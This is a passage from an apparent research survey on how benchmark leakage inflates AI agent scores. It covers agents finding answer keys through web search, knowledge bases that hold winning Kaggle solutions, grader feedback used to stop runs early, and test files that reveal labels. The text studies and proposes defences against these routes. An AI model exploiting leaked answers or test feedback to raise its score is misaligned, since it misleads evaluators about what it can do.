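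Hazard ratios can't go into the inflation formula, because they measure how soon an agent reaches the answer. If a leak lets an agent find the right answer at the fifth step instead of the twelfth, the ratio rises but the score stays the same. Hazard ratios are more useful as a warning of leakage. On four benchmarks, once the agent had found the wording of its question, it was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as likely to retrieve the answer at each later step.

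Commercial agents show less of their work, so Wang and colleagues searched the pages these agents visited for the question and checked the matches by hand. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Step Deep Research had a leakage rate of 9% and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

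Gemini's 60% is by far the highest leakage rate of any agent the team tested on MedQA, yet search raised its score by only two questions in total. Gemini could answer nearly every question from memory, so leakage probably inflated its score by about 2 points or less. The inflation could be slightly more if searching also led the agent to miss some questions it would otherwise have got right. The same leakage rate would inflate a score much more on a harder test. If an agent found the answers to 60% of the questions and could otherwise have solved only 40% of those, the leaks could add as much as 36 points.

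### Where "up to 4%" comes from

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at "up to 4%" in their abstract, and in their introduction they attribute this figure to the biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They don't show the calculation, but the figure seems to be the 4.05-point difference between the agent's score on all of HLE-149 (24.83%) and its score on the 77 questions with no leakage of any kind (20.78%).

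Three questions on HLE-149 had answer leakage. The agent got all three right, so marking them wrong would lower its score by 2 points, and a blocked rerun couldn't lower it by more. The three questions with only context leakage added nothing, because the agent got them all wrong. The rest of the 4 points comes from 66 questions where the search results merely included a suspicious link. The agent did somewhat better on those than on the 77 with no leakage, but with groups of that size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

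The same subtraction gives absurd results on other benchmarks. On MedQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without leakage than on the whole benchmark, which would mean that leakage lowered its score by 1.5 points. On MedMCQA, where the agent retrieved the answers to a quarter of the questions, leakage would have lowered its score by 2.9 points.

Inflation is likely to be largest on MedMCQA, and the published counts allow a rough estimate. The agent answered 481 of the 507 leaked questions correctly, or 94.9%. The formula also requires the share it would have answered correctly without the leak. Nobody measured that share, so the estimate depends on an assumed value.

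- **The leaked questions were like the others.** The agent got 84.7% of the other 1,582 questions right. The inflation is then 24.3% × (94.9 − 84.7), or about 2.5 points.
- **Without the leak, search would have been no help.** The agent's score on the whole benchmark without search was 72.5%. The inflation is then 24.3% × (94.9 − 72.5), or about 5.4 points.

This puts the corrected score between 82% and 85%, instead of 87.3%. Neither assumption sets a firm limit, because the inflation would be about 8 points if the leaked questions were as hard for the agent as those where it found the wording but no answer. On the other five benchmarks, the second assumption gives an inflation of 0.2 to 1.7 points.

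The headline figure is therefore at least twice what it should be for the benchmark it refers to, and may be too low for MedMCQA. A blocked rerun of the 507 questions would determine the correct figure for this agent. It would cost little, since Wang and colleagues spent $384 running Tongyi Deep Research for the whole study.

### Leaked questions are not a random sample

These studies are difficult mostly because they compare leaked questions with other questions. Anything that affects both the chance of a leak and the chance of a correct answer will distort the comparison, a problem called confounding. It can make the effect of leakage look smaller or larger than it is. A hard question keeps an agent searching for longer, which gives it more chances to find a copy. Old, well-known questions have the most copies online, and may also be the easiest for a model to answer.

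Differences between agents can also distort comparisons of runs with and without leakage. *TaxoBench* (2026) asks agents to find and organise the papers on a topic, and takes its reference answers from published survey articles. In 504 runs by seven agents, the audit found 119 retrievals of the survey that the agent was supposed to reconstruct. Qwen's agent made 77, and the other six made between 4 and 10 each. The leaks were concentrated in the weakest agents, so pooling the runs could make leakage appear to lower scores.

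*ResearchQA* (2025), which draws scholarly questions from survey articles, compared each system's leaked answers with its other answers. Among 13 systems with some leakage, 8 scored higher on the leaked answers and 5 scored lower. For OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, the 28 leaked answers scored 3.0 points lower than the rest, and for Sonar Deep Research the 21 leaked answers scored 1.1 points higher. The paper describes the advantage as small and inconsistent. That may be right, since a long answer graded on many separate points is harder to copy than a multiple-choice letter. But each system had only 20 or 30 leaked answers, and the paper did not check that the questions were equally hard, so a real advantage could have gone undetected.

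Dropping the leaked questions can also bias the score. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of automatically written literature surveys, confirmed leakage in 93 of 197 outputs (47%) from deep research agents. Scoring only the other 104 would cover a smaller, different set of topics. If the leaked topics were harder or easier than the rest, that difference alone would bias the score.

A blocked rerun avoids these problems by comparing results on the same question with and without blocking. Its own weakness is that an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice.

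### Chance differences between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified without changing anything. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose its most likely word every time, didn't remove the variation. Tiny numerical differences in how the computer runs the model can change an early word, and the run then takes a different course.

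Those agents used mid-sized models that were already behind the best ones. Results for newer models are steadier but still vary between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, three complete runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Grading can cause part of this variation. When the same language model graded one fixed set of GPT-5.4 trajectories three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.95 points.

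Four of the five score drops in the BrowseComp audit are smaller than 3 points, so comparing one complete run on the open web with one complete blocked run could easily give the wrong answer. Rerunning only the leaked questions, several times each, and keeping the other results unchanged is better because it removes the noise from the unleaked questions.

Some noise remains, because chance affects some questions much more than others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also found, on two benchmarks of research-style questions, that stability varies with task difficulty and the model. If the leaked questions are mostly borderline, a single rerun provides little information about them.

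A more serious error arises when evaluators look for leaks only among correct answers. These answers can only stay correct or become wrong, so rerunning them will lower the score even if the leak made no difference. The effect can be large. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, but solved only 49.1% every time in five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 lost three BrowseComp answers in its multi-agent rerun, and it might have lost some of them even if the leak had made no difference.

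### Adding a control group

A control group shows how much of the drop would have happened without the leak. The evaluator picks questions that didn't leak, runs them again under the same restrictions, and subtracts their change from the change on the leaked questions:

inflation = leakage rate × [(drop on leaked questions) − (drop on control questions)]

This also accounts for any legitimate pages the restrictions remove, provided the control questions depend on such pages about as much as the other questions do. If the evaluator audited only correct answers, the control questions must also be ones the agent got right the first time.

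*CleanScore* (2026) used this calculation, known as difference in differences, to study training contamination. It trained a model on some test questions, then tested it on thoroughly reworded versions of those questions and of others it hadn't been trained on. Accuracy rose from 37.6% to 60.2% on the 93 rewordings of leaked questions and fell from 41.0% to 39.8% on the 83 others. The estimated effect is 22.6 + 1.2, or 23.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 to 38.7. Even with a very strong leak and more than 80 questions in each group, the effect could plausibly be near 10 points or near 40.

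The control questions need to resemble the leaked ones. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used strict matching to test whether models locate bugs more easily in SWE-bench Verified than in similar code outside it. The models had no web access, so this tested memory, but the same design would work for retrieval. Before seeing any model's answers, they paired each benchmark task with another bug fix from the same software project that was merged within a year of it, had a description of similar length, and changed at most one file more or fewer. They removed any pair in which either description gave away the file to be changed, which left 100 of the original 199 pairs.

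GPT-4.1 named a correct file in its first three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23. Because the interval includes zero, the gap does not establish contamination, and Yang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

Leaked groups are often smaller than that. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had about 27 leaked questions in the BrowseComp audit. Its score on them dropped by 26 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 50 if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Because those questions are only 2.1% of the test, the leak inflated the overall score by between about 0 and 1.1 points. For Agents-A1, the same calculation gives 4.0 to 6.1 points. Even a very imprecise estimate of the leak's effect on the leaked questions can therefore be precise enough to correct the overall score.

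Everything else about the rerun should stay the same, including the time limit and the number of attempts. In their own tests, Pang and colleagues let Glasseeker-9B restart up to four times if it ran out of steps without answering. This raised its BrowseComp score from 54.5% to 61.6%, a larger change than the leak made to the score of any of the five agents they audited. Changing the restart rule between the first run and the blocked one could therefore hide a serious leak or make it look as if there was one when there wasn't.

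### Applying the figures to newer models

Several of these measurements concern models that their makers have since replaced. Han and colleagues tested the mid-2025 versions of Perplexity's agents. The Gemini Deep Research agent was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, calls that model an upgrade to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.6 is at least two versions behind. The agents in the BrowseComp audit of October 2026 are more recent.

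Newer models could show more inflation or less. A stronger model can answer more of the leaked questions without help, so each leak adds less to its score, as with Gemini on MedQA. But it may also search for longer, recognise more benchmarks and open more kinds of file, which would raise the leakage rate. An inflation figure from one model therefore does not justify correcting another model's score by that amount, even on the same benchmark.

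## How domain knowledge bases take in benchmark solutions

An agent's knowledge base can contain solutions to the benchmark it is tested on. The trajectory may then show no search for an answer key, because someone collected the material long before the test and the agent only has to consult its knowledge base. This risk is especially clear in agents for machine-learning engineering, since many of them come with a library of expert advice and their builders often test them on MLE-bench.

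### MLE-bench and its public winners

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tests for agents. The human entrants received training data, built a model to predict, for example, taxi fares or a dog's breed, and submitted predictions for test data whose answers Kaggle kept secret. Kaggle doesn't provide those test sets, so Chan and colleagues split the public training data into new training and test sets. The agent sees the answers only for the training set. A grading program scores the agent's predictions on the test set and compares the score with the human leaderboard. The main result is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal. According to Jin and colleagues, the best agent's medal rate rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026.

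Successful Kaggle teams often explain their methods in the competition's forum, and some also share their code. For *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,237 forum posts with valid solutions to 455 competitions. Such posts are valuable in a knowledge base because they record small tricks that can noticeably improve a model. But MLE-bench tests agents on 75 Kaggle competitions, and a post about one of them gives an agent something close to an answer key.

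### From forum post to prompt

In AI4Code, one of the 75 competitions, entrants received programming notebooks with the code cells in order and had to work out where the text cells belonged among them. The winning team published its solution in November 2022. That post could reach an agent if somebody included it in a knowledge base built roughly as Luo and colleagues built theirs.

1. A program collects the post. Luo and colleagues archived posts along with the descriptions of their competitions, so at this point the link to AI4Code is intact. But the same solution may also arrive as a GitHub repository with an unrelated name, or in a later paper that describes the method. Those copies may never have carried the competition's name.
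2. A language model summarises the document. It might reduce the post to "read the whole notebook as one sequence and predict each text cell's relative position". The advice no longer mentions AI4Code, so the link survives only if the system stores the source in a separate field.
3. The system labels the entry by subject. AutoMind has 11 top-level categories, such as computer vision, each with subcategories, such as image classification. A model chooses the labels in five separate attempts and the system takes a vote. The labels describe the kind of problem and say nothing about where the advice came from.
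4. The system indexes the entry, typically by turning its text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Entries about similar subjects get similar numbers.
5. When the agent starts a task, the system labels the task in the same way, retrieves the closest entries and ranks them. AutoMind removes solutions and tricks that belong to the target task at this step.
6. The harness puts the remaining entries into the agent's prompt. When AutoMind asks the model to improve a solution, its prompt introduces the entries as tricks "that have proved useful for the task".

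Filtering by name at the fifth step can catch only entries that still have a name attached. If the filter misses an entry distilled from the target task's own winning solution, the agent is likely to receive it, because retrieval will usually rank that entry among the closest matches to the task.

Advice is even harder to trace to its source when a system merges it from many sources. Jin and colleagues condensed 1,068 pieces of advice about debugging and improving models into 16 entries, none of which belongs to a single competition. They had excluded the target tasks beforehand and kept a record of which pieces went into each entry. Without that record, an evaluator who discovered a forbidden source would have to rebuild every entry it might have influenced.

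### AutoMind with and without its knowledge base

AutoMind writes several draft solutions, runs them, and keeps improving or debugging them. It uses research papers mainly for the drafts and tricks from forums mainly for the improvements. It then submits the solution that did best on validation data, which is training data it sets aside to test its models.

Luo and colleagues tested it on 15 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks, with three 24-hour runs per task. They reported the win rate, the share of human entrants whose scores the agent beat, which can't be compared with a medal rate. The table gives the average over the three runs with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model. AIDE is an earlier agent without such a knowledge base.

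| Agent | 6 easy tasks | 5 medium tasks | 4 hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMind with knowledge | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| AutoMind without knowledge | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| AIDE | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The knowledge base added about 8 points to the overall figure, which is the mean of the scores for the three difficulty levels. Nearly all of the gain came from the easy and medium tasks. Without the knowledge base, AutoMind did slightly worse than AIDE, so its lead in average win rate depends on what the knowledge base contains.

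The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from useful expertise and how much from leakage, because switching off the knowledge base removes both. If S is the agent's score with each version of the knowledge base, the gain splits into two parts:

S(full) − S(none) = [S(clean) − S(none)] + [S(full) − S(clean)]

The first bracket is the value of legitimate expertise, and the second is the inflation. Luo and colleagues measured only the left-hand side. To separate the two brackets, they would have needed a third set of runs with a knowledge base that excluded everything derived from the target tasks.

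Their filter makes serious leakage less likely, but it has gaps. They say it removes solutions and tricks for the same task, and don't mention papers. It could therefore let through a paper in which the winners explain their method, or a write-up from a later edition of the competition, though they don't report finding either.

Legitimate papers could plausibly produce a large gain. Luo and colleagues also tested AutoMind on data from BELKA, a 2024 competition on predicting whether small molecules bind to proteins. In their case study, the agent based its model on two retrieved papers about a closely related problem, published in 2018 and 2021, which any human entrant could have read. With DeepSeek-V3, the average score on this task was 0.39 with the knowledge base and 0.19 without it. The papers may not explain the whole difference, since the agent could also use forum tricks from other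 competitions. Still, Jin and colleagues more than doubled their agent's average score with a knowledge base that excluded the target tasks, so an 8-point gain could occur without a leak.

Jin and colleagues didn't measure the second bracket either, because all their knowledge bases were clean. A direct test would run the same agent with a clean knowledge base and with a copy that has the winning write-ups for the target tasks restored. It should keep the amount of retrieved text equal, so that a longer prompt doesn't affect the result, and repeat each task several times. Only the tasks with a published winning solution would need the extra runs, which limits the size of the experiment.

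### KAPSO's repositories

*KAPSO* (Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani, 2026) describes a system that draws on a wider range of sources: repositories, documentation, scientific papers, web material, internal notes and "benchmark artifacts". The released knowledge base covers more than 2,000 widely used data and machine learning repositories. The system sorts what it learns from them into four kinds of page: principles, implementations, heuristics and environment requirements.

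Some of this knowledge reaches the agent as working code. At the start of a task, KAPSO looks for a repository that fits the goal and gives the match a confidence score ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is at least a threshold τ, the agent starts from that repository's code. Otherwise it starts from an empty project or a template. If the matched repository were the winning entry to the target competition, the agent would start with a finished solution and would only have to make the code run and fit the new data split.

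KAPSO earned medals in 50.67% of the MLE-bench competitions, compared with 35.11% for R&D-Agent, which the paper calls the best open-source competitor. The two tied at 68.18% on the easiest group of tasks, and KAPSO's lead came from the harder ones. But the leaderboard lists KAPSO, under the team name Leeroo, with Gemini 3 Pro and 24 hours per task, and R&D-Agent with GPT-5 and 12 hours. The paper reports no run without the knowledge base, so its results don't set even an upper limit on how much the knowledge contributed.

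In the January 2026 paper, Nadafian and colleagues state no rule for excluding the target competitions, but this is not evidence of a leak. They may have excluded the competitions without reporting it, and widely used repositories are often general software libraries without competition solutions. "Benchmark artifacts" could also mean something harmless, such as evaluation scripts. KAPSO records the repository, file path and version behind each piece of knowledge, and the team says its release includes a list of all the repositories. An outside auditor could compare that list with known solutions to the 75 competitions, but would have to check more than the repository names, since a name may not mention the competition the repository was written for.

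### Feedback from the grader

Nadafian and colleagues also disclose that a KAPSO run stops early once MLE-bench's grader reports a medal. Otherwise, the run ends after 24 hours or $200 of spending. The early stop lets information from the hidden test set influence the run, even if the agent never sees a test answer.

Stopping early helps when the agent would otherwise have replaced a medal-winning submission with one that did better on its own validation data but worse on the test. If the agent would have kept the medal-winning submission anyway, stopping early changes nothing. The gap between validation and test error can be large. In one run by Jin and colleagues on the Estonian electricity task, the agent's solution had an average error of 29 on its validation data and 234 on the hidden test. The agent had no way of knowing this, but would have learned it at once from a grader's report.

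Repeated attempts add to the advantage. Suppose that each submission has an independent chance p of earning a medal. An agent that makes k submissions and stops at the first medal succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 5, the chance that at least one submission succeeds is 67%, compared with 20% for an agent that must pick one of its five submissions blindly. The real advantage is smaller, because submissions from the same run resemble each other and an agent's own validation data usually helps it choose.

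Statisticians have studied this problem for benchmarks in general. If a model is chosen without looking at the test results, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its test score is likely to stray from its true accuracy. With n independent test examples, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that this guarantee no longer applies directly once test results influence the choice of model, even if the test set stays hidden and none of it was in the training data. It describes one remedy, the Ladder, a leaderboard that updates a score only after a sufficiently large improvement. A report of "medal" or "no medal" also carries less information than a full score, but it is about as useful to an agent as a yes-or-no answer can be, because the leaderboard result is the medal rate.

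MLE-bench provides a server that lets agents check a submission's structure without revealing its score. A harness that calls the full grader during a run bypasses this protection.

Some task files have also revealed test answers. Chan and colleagues list four competitions with this problem: gesture recognition, smartphone positioning, kidney segmentation and Random Acts of Pizza. In the pizza task, a field naming the person who gave the pizza reveals whether the request succeeded. The four tasks make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so exploiting them all could raise a medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points. The maintainers postponed the repairs to avoid invalidating results already on the leaderboard. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) repaired the first three for its own experiments by changing the files that agents receive, but kept the same data split and hidden answers.

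A knowledge base can make these flaws easier to exploit, because a single forum post or stored lesson could point the agent to the revealing field, which it might never have noticed alone. Random Acts of Pizza was among AutoMind's 15 tasks, but Luo and colleagues don't report that the agent used the field.

The leaderboard had a "Known Leakage" column for entries whose builders reported using leaked test labels. In a copy from early 2026, it marked two entries: Disarray, which had the highest medal rate at 77.78%, and LoongFlow, at 62.66%. KAPSO's entry had a dash, but the column relied on teams' disclosures, so a dash couldn't show that an entry hadn't used leaked labels.

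### Search and memory across tasks

According to Jin and colleagues, the agents MLE-STAR and MARS search the web during a task for strong models and winning solutions to similar tasks, and neither system's builders report restricting the search to other competitions. The most similar task on the web is the target competition itself, so an unrestricted search could easily return its winning write-up.

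Other agents keep lessons from their own earlier runs. ML-Master 2.0 stores "prior wisdom", and AIBuildAI-2 adds the lessons of completed runs to an external knowledge base. The table compares what is known about each system, and its last four rows rely on the survey by Jin and colleagues.

| System | Source of knowledge | Reported protection against target-task material |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMind | Forum posts and papers | Removes same-task solutions and tricks at retrieval |
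| KAPSO | Repositories, papers, web material and other sources | No exclusion rule stated |
| MLE-STAR and MARS | Web search during the task | No restriction to other tasks reported |
| AutoMLGen and MLEvolve | Knowledge bases built beforehand | Exclusion of target tasks not reported |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Lessons from earlier runs | Excludes benchmark competitions by name |
| AIBuildAI-2 | External knowledge and lessons from earlier runs | Not among the systems listed as excluding targets |

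MLE-STAR and MLEvolve check the code they write for train-test leakage, a programming error in which a model learns from data meant for testing it. That check would not detect a winning solution in the agent's notes, so readers can easily misread a statement that one of these systems "checks for leakage".

Excluding competitions by name protects ML-Master 2.0 from the most direct leak but leaves related editions available, such as the two Mathematical Olympiad prizes. Task order also matters when an agent keeps memory between tasks, and MLE-bench doesn't specify an order for its 75 tasks. These include the December 2021 and May 2022 editions of Kaggle's Tabular Playground Series. An agent that attempts the May edition first may carry into the December edition a lesson that people learned only from December's results.

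The reverse order is leakage only if the December edition influenced the May one. Otherwise it would do no harm, and the test of influence that Jin and colleagues apply would allow it. A strictly chronological rule is easier to apply, but it excludes some harmless lessons.

Chan and colleagues recommend running each task at least three times. If the agent's memory carries over between runs, each repeat starts with lessons about the task being tested. KAPSO's memory, for example, stores lessons from run logs, code changes and evaluator feedback, and its designers intend those lessons to be reusable. If that feedback came from the hidden test set, later runs would also have access to test information. An evaluator can prevent both problems by restoring the same saved copy of the memory before every repeat and keeping test results out of it.

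Running many tasks at once with a shared memory is also risky, because the order in which lessons arrive depends on which runs finish first. Nobody can reconstruct that order unless the harness records when each lesson was written and read.

### The AI4Code dispute and the leaderboard pause

These cases are hard to judge from outside, as an argument on GitHub shows. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted scores for Cobra Agent, a system from the company Dalpha. The commenter pjwb-hue noticed that it had scored between 0.855 and 0.861 on AI4Code. No other agent had exceeded 0.836, and a bronze medal required 0.853.

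Dalpha later published some of the code its agent had written. The commenter found six design choices that it shared with the winning team's 2022 write-up, including reading the whole notebook at once and predicting each cell's relative position. The second-place team had used a very different design. The commenter quoted MLE-bench's rule that agents may not view solutions online, but stressed that the similarity didn't imply anything improper, since a model trained on public Kaggle pages could have reproduced the design from memory.

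BenMyoung said the agent didn't use web search but did download pretrained models while running. The commenter then asked whether the agent had a knowledge base, solution templates or prompts written for particular competitions. In their next message, BenMyoung promised to update the submission when new criteria came out, but didn't answer that question.

The published code can't show where the agent got the design. The agent might have found it by experiment, remembered it from training or read it in a knowledge base, and the final program could look the same in all three cases. A check for copied code would be weak evidence, because an agent that follows a written summary produces new code. To tell the explanations apart, a reviewer would need the agent's full trajectory and a list of everything it could retrieve.

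Another commenter, snl3576, asked about grader feedback. Cobra Agent's tool for checking submissions ran the full grading command, which outputs the score and the medal thresholds. BenMyoung replied that the tool discarded this output and showed the agent only whether the submission was valid. The visible code matched this account, but the function that ran the command wasn't public.

MLE-bench's maintainers paused new submissions in April 2026. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) cites a note dated 24 April. Jin and colleagues say the pause was meant to ensure fair and comparable results. They give concerns about agents' knowledge sources and memory as one reason, though this is their account and not the maintainers' wording.

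The submission from warlockee, made during the pause, states that the harness gives the agent no signals from the hidden test set while it works. That rules out a grader that reports medals during the run. The statement doesn't cover information the agent had before it started, so a team whose knowledge base contained the winning write-up for every task could truthfully say the same.

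## Separating knowledge sources from test tasks

To keep winning solutions out of a knowledge base, its builder must decide which other tasks the agent may learn from. The four common rules, roughly from weakest to strongest, are to exclude the target task by name, exclude its whole series, admit only material dated before the target's deadline, and admit only source tasks that the target can't have influenced.

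### Two Olympiad prizes under four rules

The two Progress Prizes of the AI Mathematical Olympiad show how the rules differ. Both were Kaggle competitions for models that solve mathematics problems, and a gold-medal notebook from the second reuses the first winner's code. The first ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024. Team Numina won it in a field of 1,161 teams, according to ANP Persportaal's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. The organiser, AIMO Prize, paid prizes only to teams that published their code, method, data and model parameters, so the winning solution is public. The second competition opened on 17 October 2024 with 110 harder problems, according to the overview copied in 김정은's *[Kaggle] AI MO* (2024).

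Suppose Prize 1 is the target. Excluding it by name leaves in the Prize 2 material, including that notebook, and may also miss what the Prize 1 winners published elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* describes the winning recipe in detail, but a builder who collected it as an ordinary blog post might never have linked it to the competition. AutoMind's same-task filter is close to this rule of excluding by name.

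Excluding the whole series also removes Prize 2. The builder has to recognise the series first, which is easy with numbered prizes but harder when a later edition has a new title. This rule also does not exclude an unrelated competition whose winners reused Numina's published code or data.

A date rule with the cutoff at the deadline removes Prize 2 and everything written about the winning solution after the result, but it keeps whatever entrants shared during the competition, which can be valuable. Hugging Face recounts that the winning team's best score on the public leaderboard was 8 out of 50 before a public notebook by another entrant, Abdur Rafae, prompted the team to look at training its model to run code. Code execution became a central part of the winning solution, which scored 29 out of 50 on the private problems. An agent that reads Rafae's notebook therefore gets a strong hint.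 Moving the cutoff to the opening day would remove the notebook.

Under the fourth rule, which Jin and colleagues use, every source must be what they call a causal non-descendant of the target. To picture this, draw an arrow from competition A to competition B if anyone in B could have used something that came out of A. The permitted sources for a target t are then

S(t) = {s : s ≠ t, and no chain of arrows leads from t to s}

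Indirect links also rule a competition out. If the winners of a third competition copied code from the Prize 2 notebook, that competition would be off limits for Prize 1, even if its winners had never heard of Prize 1. The target's own material, including Rafae's notebook, is also excluded.

If Prize 2 is the target instead, material from Prize 1 is fair to use. The rules of Prize 2 let entrants use freely available outside data and pretrained models, so any of them could have started from Numina's work. In the table, the target is Prize 1 for the first three columns of material and Prize 2 for the last.

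| Rule | Numina's own write-up | Rafae's notebook | Prize 2 notebook with reused code | Prize 1's winning code, for Prize 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude by name | Out, if labelled | Out | In | In |
| Exclude the series | Out, if labelled | Out | Out | Out |
| Dated before the deadline | Out | In | Out | In |
| No influence from the target | Out | Out | Out | In |

Only the fourth rule gives the right result in every column, but a stricter cutoff on the day the target opened would protect Prize 1 just as well, because nothing written before then can derive from the target. That cutoff would require only reliable dates, although an author may edit a post long after its original date. The influence rule keeps more material, including later competitions unrelated to the target, but somebody has to judge each later competition and may miss an influence that its winners never acknowledged.

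### How MLE-InsightBench chose its sources

MLE-InsightBench, which Jin and colleagues released in October 2026, applies the influence rule to a whole benchmark. The team started with public records of Kaggle competitions and kept those from 2020 or later that used Python, had downloadable data, and had at least one gold-medal solution needing no outside datasets. They excluded Kaggle's practice competitions, which left 191, and then removed 18 that didn't involve training a model.

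They then grouped the remaining 173 competitions by subject, using a language model to turn each description into an embedding and a clustering program to group similar embeddings. This produced 12 clusters and left 7 competitions unassigned, one of which they moved by hand into the cluster that held its other editions. They dropped all 8 competitions in the audio cluster because none could serve as a target. They also dropped 4 competitions that lacked a write-up from a top team and one whose data was no longer public. That left 160 competitions in 12 domains, including a residual group called "Other".

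One competition from each domain became a target, and the other 148 became sources. To limit computing costs, a target's known solutions had to run in 25.5 minutes or less on average. The team also ruled out some competitions that were hard to reproduce. They then chose the competition with the fastest solutions among each domain's eligible competitions from the most recent year. They chose the targets before any model extracted advice, so the choice could not depend on how much the advice helped.

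Jin and colleagues disqualify a source if it is a later edition of the target or reuses the target's solutions. They don't explain how they searched for reuse. Later editions are easy to recognise, but borrowed code may carry no acknowledgement, so checking for reuse is the least certain part of the split.

They rejected a purely chronological split because the newest competition in a domain was sometimes unsuitable as a target, and because the split would have meant discarding useful sources. As a result, some advice may be newer than the task it helps with. For example, the target NFL Player Contact dates from 2022, while the sources include the Image Matching Challenge 2024. A lesson from 2024 could reach the 2022 task because every target receives the general advice on debugging and improving models, which draws on sources from all domains. That is harmless unless the lesson originally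 came from the NFL competition, which is hard to rule out because ideas often spread between competitions without any record of their origin. Anyone copying this design should check each source against every target that will receive advice from it, rather than just the target in its own domain.

The team also had to restrict what the agent writing the advice could read, because winners' write-ups often link to other pages. Its workspace contained only source competitions. A blocklist of 1,985 address patterns, taken from links in the targets' descriptions, write-ups and notebooks, filtered its web access. The list blocked all sub-pages of any Kaggle competition or GitHub repository linked from that material. The team exempted general documentation and tutorials by hand. A page about a target could still get through if a source write-up linked to it but none of the target's own material did.

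The agent being tested had no web search. It could see only the public data for its task, not the hidden test labels.

### A large gain from clean knowledge

The advice consisted of 12 summaries of good practice in a domain, 148 accounts of what distinguished the winning solutions to a competition, and 16 general entries on debugging and improvement. Each agent received its own domain's summary, the accounts of the source competitions in that domain, and all 16 general entries. In one condition, the competition accounts and general entries were "skills", and the agent saw only a skill's name and short description until it chose to open it. In another, the agent's opening prompt contained the full text of all the advice it received.

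Jin and colleagues ran each condition six times on each of the 12 targets, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model.

| Advice | Normalised score | Change from no advice | Tasks with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | – | – |
| All three kinds, as skills | 0.676 | +123.9% | 11 |
| All three kinds, in the prompt | 0.673 | +122.8% | 11 |
| Domain summaries only | 0.595 | +96.9% | 9 |
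| Competition accounts only | 0.608 | +101.4% | 8 |
| General entries only | 0.611 | +102.1% | 8 |

With all the advice provided as skills, the average score rose on all 12 tasks. After a correction for running 12 tests, the gain was statistically significant on every task except predicting the popularity of YouTube videos.

The 123.9% needs careful reading. The tasks use different measures, so the team rescaled each raw score x as

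N = (x − L) / (U − L)

where L and U are the worst and best scores that any run achieved on that task without advice or with all of it. Zero therefore means "as bad as the worst run", and a percentage gain can become enormous when the agent without advice is close to that. On Image Matching 2025, the normalised score rose by 680.8%, but the accuracy behind it rose from 21.1 to 35.2, or by about two thirds. That is still a large improvement. A stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, went from 42.8 to 52.0 on the same task with the same advice, passing the human gold-medal threshold of 43.34.

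A large gain from a knowledge base can be legitimate. If a score doubles after the builders add expert advice, a reviewer has good reason to ask where the advice came from, but the size of the gain doesn't show whether the advice was drawn from the test tasks. The competition on Estonian solar customers shows how ordinary advice can produce a gain this large. Data in that competition became available two days late, and the code the agent wrote without advice ignored the delay. In a run with advice, the agent used only figures at least 48 hours old and adjusted for the growing capacity of the solar panels. Both changes match items in the advice.

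It is less clear how much of the average gain came from the content of the advice. Agents with any kind of advice used more than three times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model writes while thinking) as agents without it, and they worked for longer. Each kind of advice on its own produced around 80% of the full gain, and in the skills condition the agent opened a skill in only 19 of 72 runs. Perhaps a long prompt about good practice makes the model more careful, whatever its details. The study had no control condition with equally long advice from an unrelated domain, which would have helped to separate the two effects. This uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion about leakage, because a gain from more careful work is also legitimate.

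### What the model may already know

The split controls the advice, but it can't rule out that a model was trained on the targets' public write-ups. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate absolute scores, but argue that it affects every condition equally, including the one without advice. Their preference for recent targets reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

The argument is reasonable, but the effect may not be quite equal. Advice from the 2024 edition of a competition could prompt the model to recall the winning approach from 2025, which it wouldn't have used otherwise. The model that wrote the advice, GPT-5.6-Sol-Pro, could also have added information about a target from its training data. A reviewer could catch this by checking the advice against its recorded source passages. The cleanest test would use targets that opened after both models had finished training.

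### MLE-Live and the position of a human entrant

*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the date rule for a different purpose. Its framework, MLE-Live, adds 12,951 forum discussions and 15,733 notebooks to the 75 competitions of MLE-bench. All of them appeared before the relevant competition's deadline, but the influence rule would remove them all because they concern the target competitions themselves.

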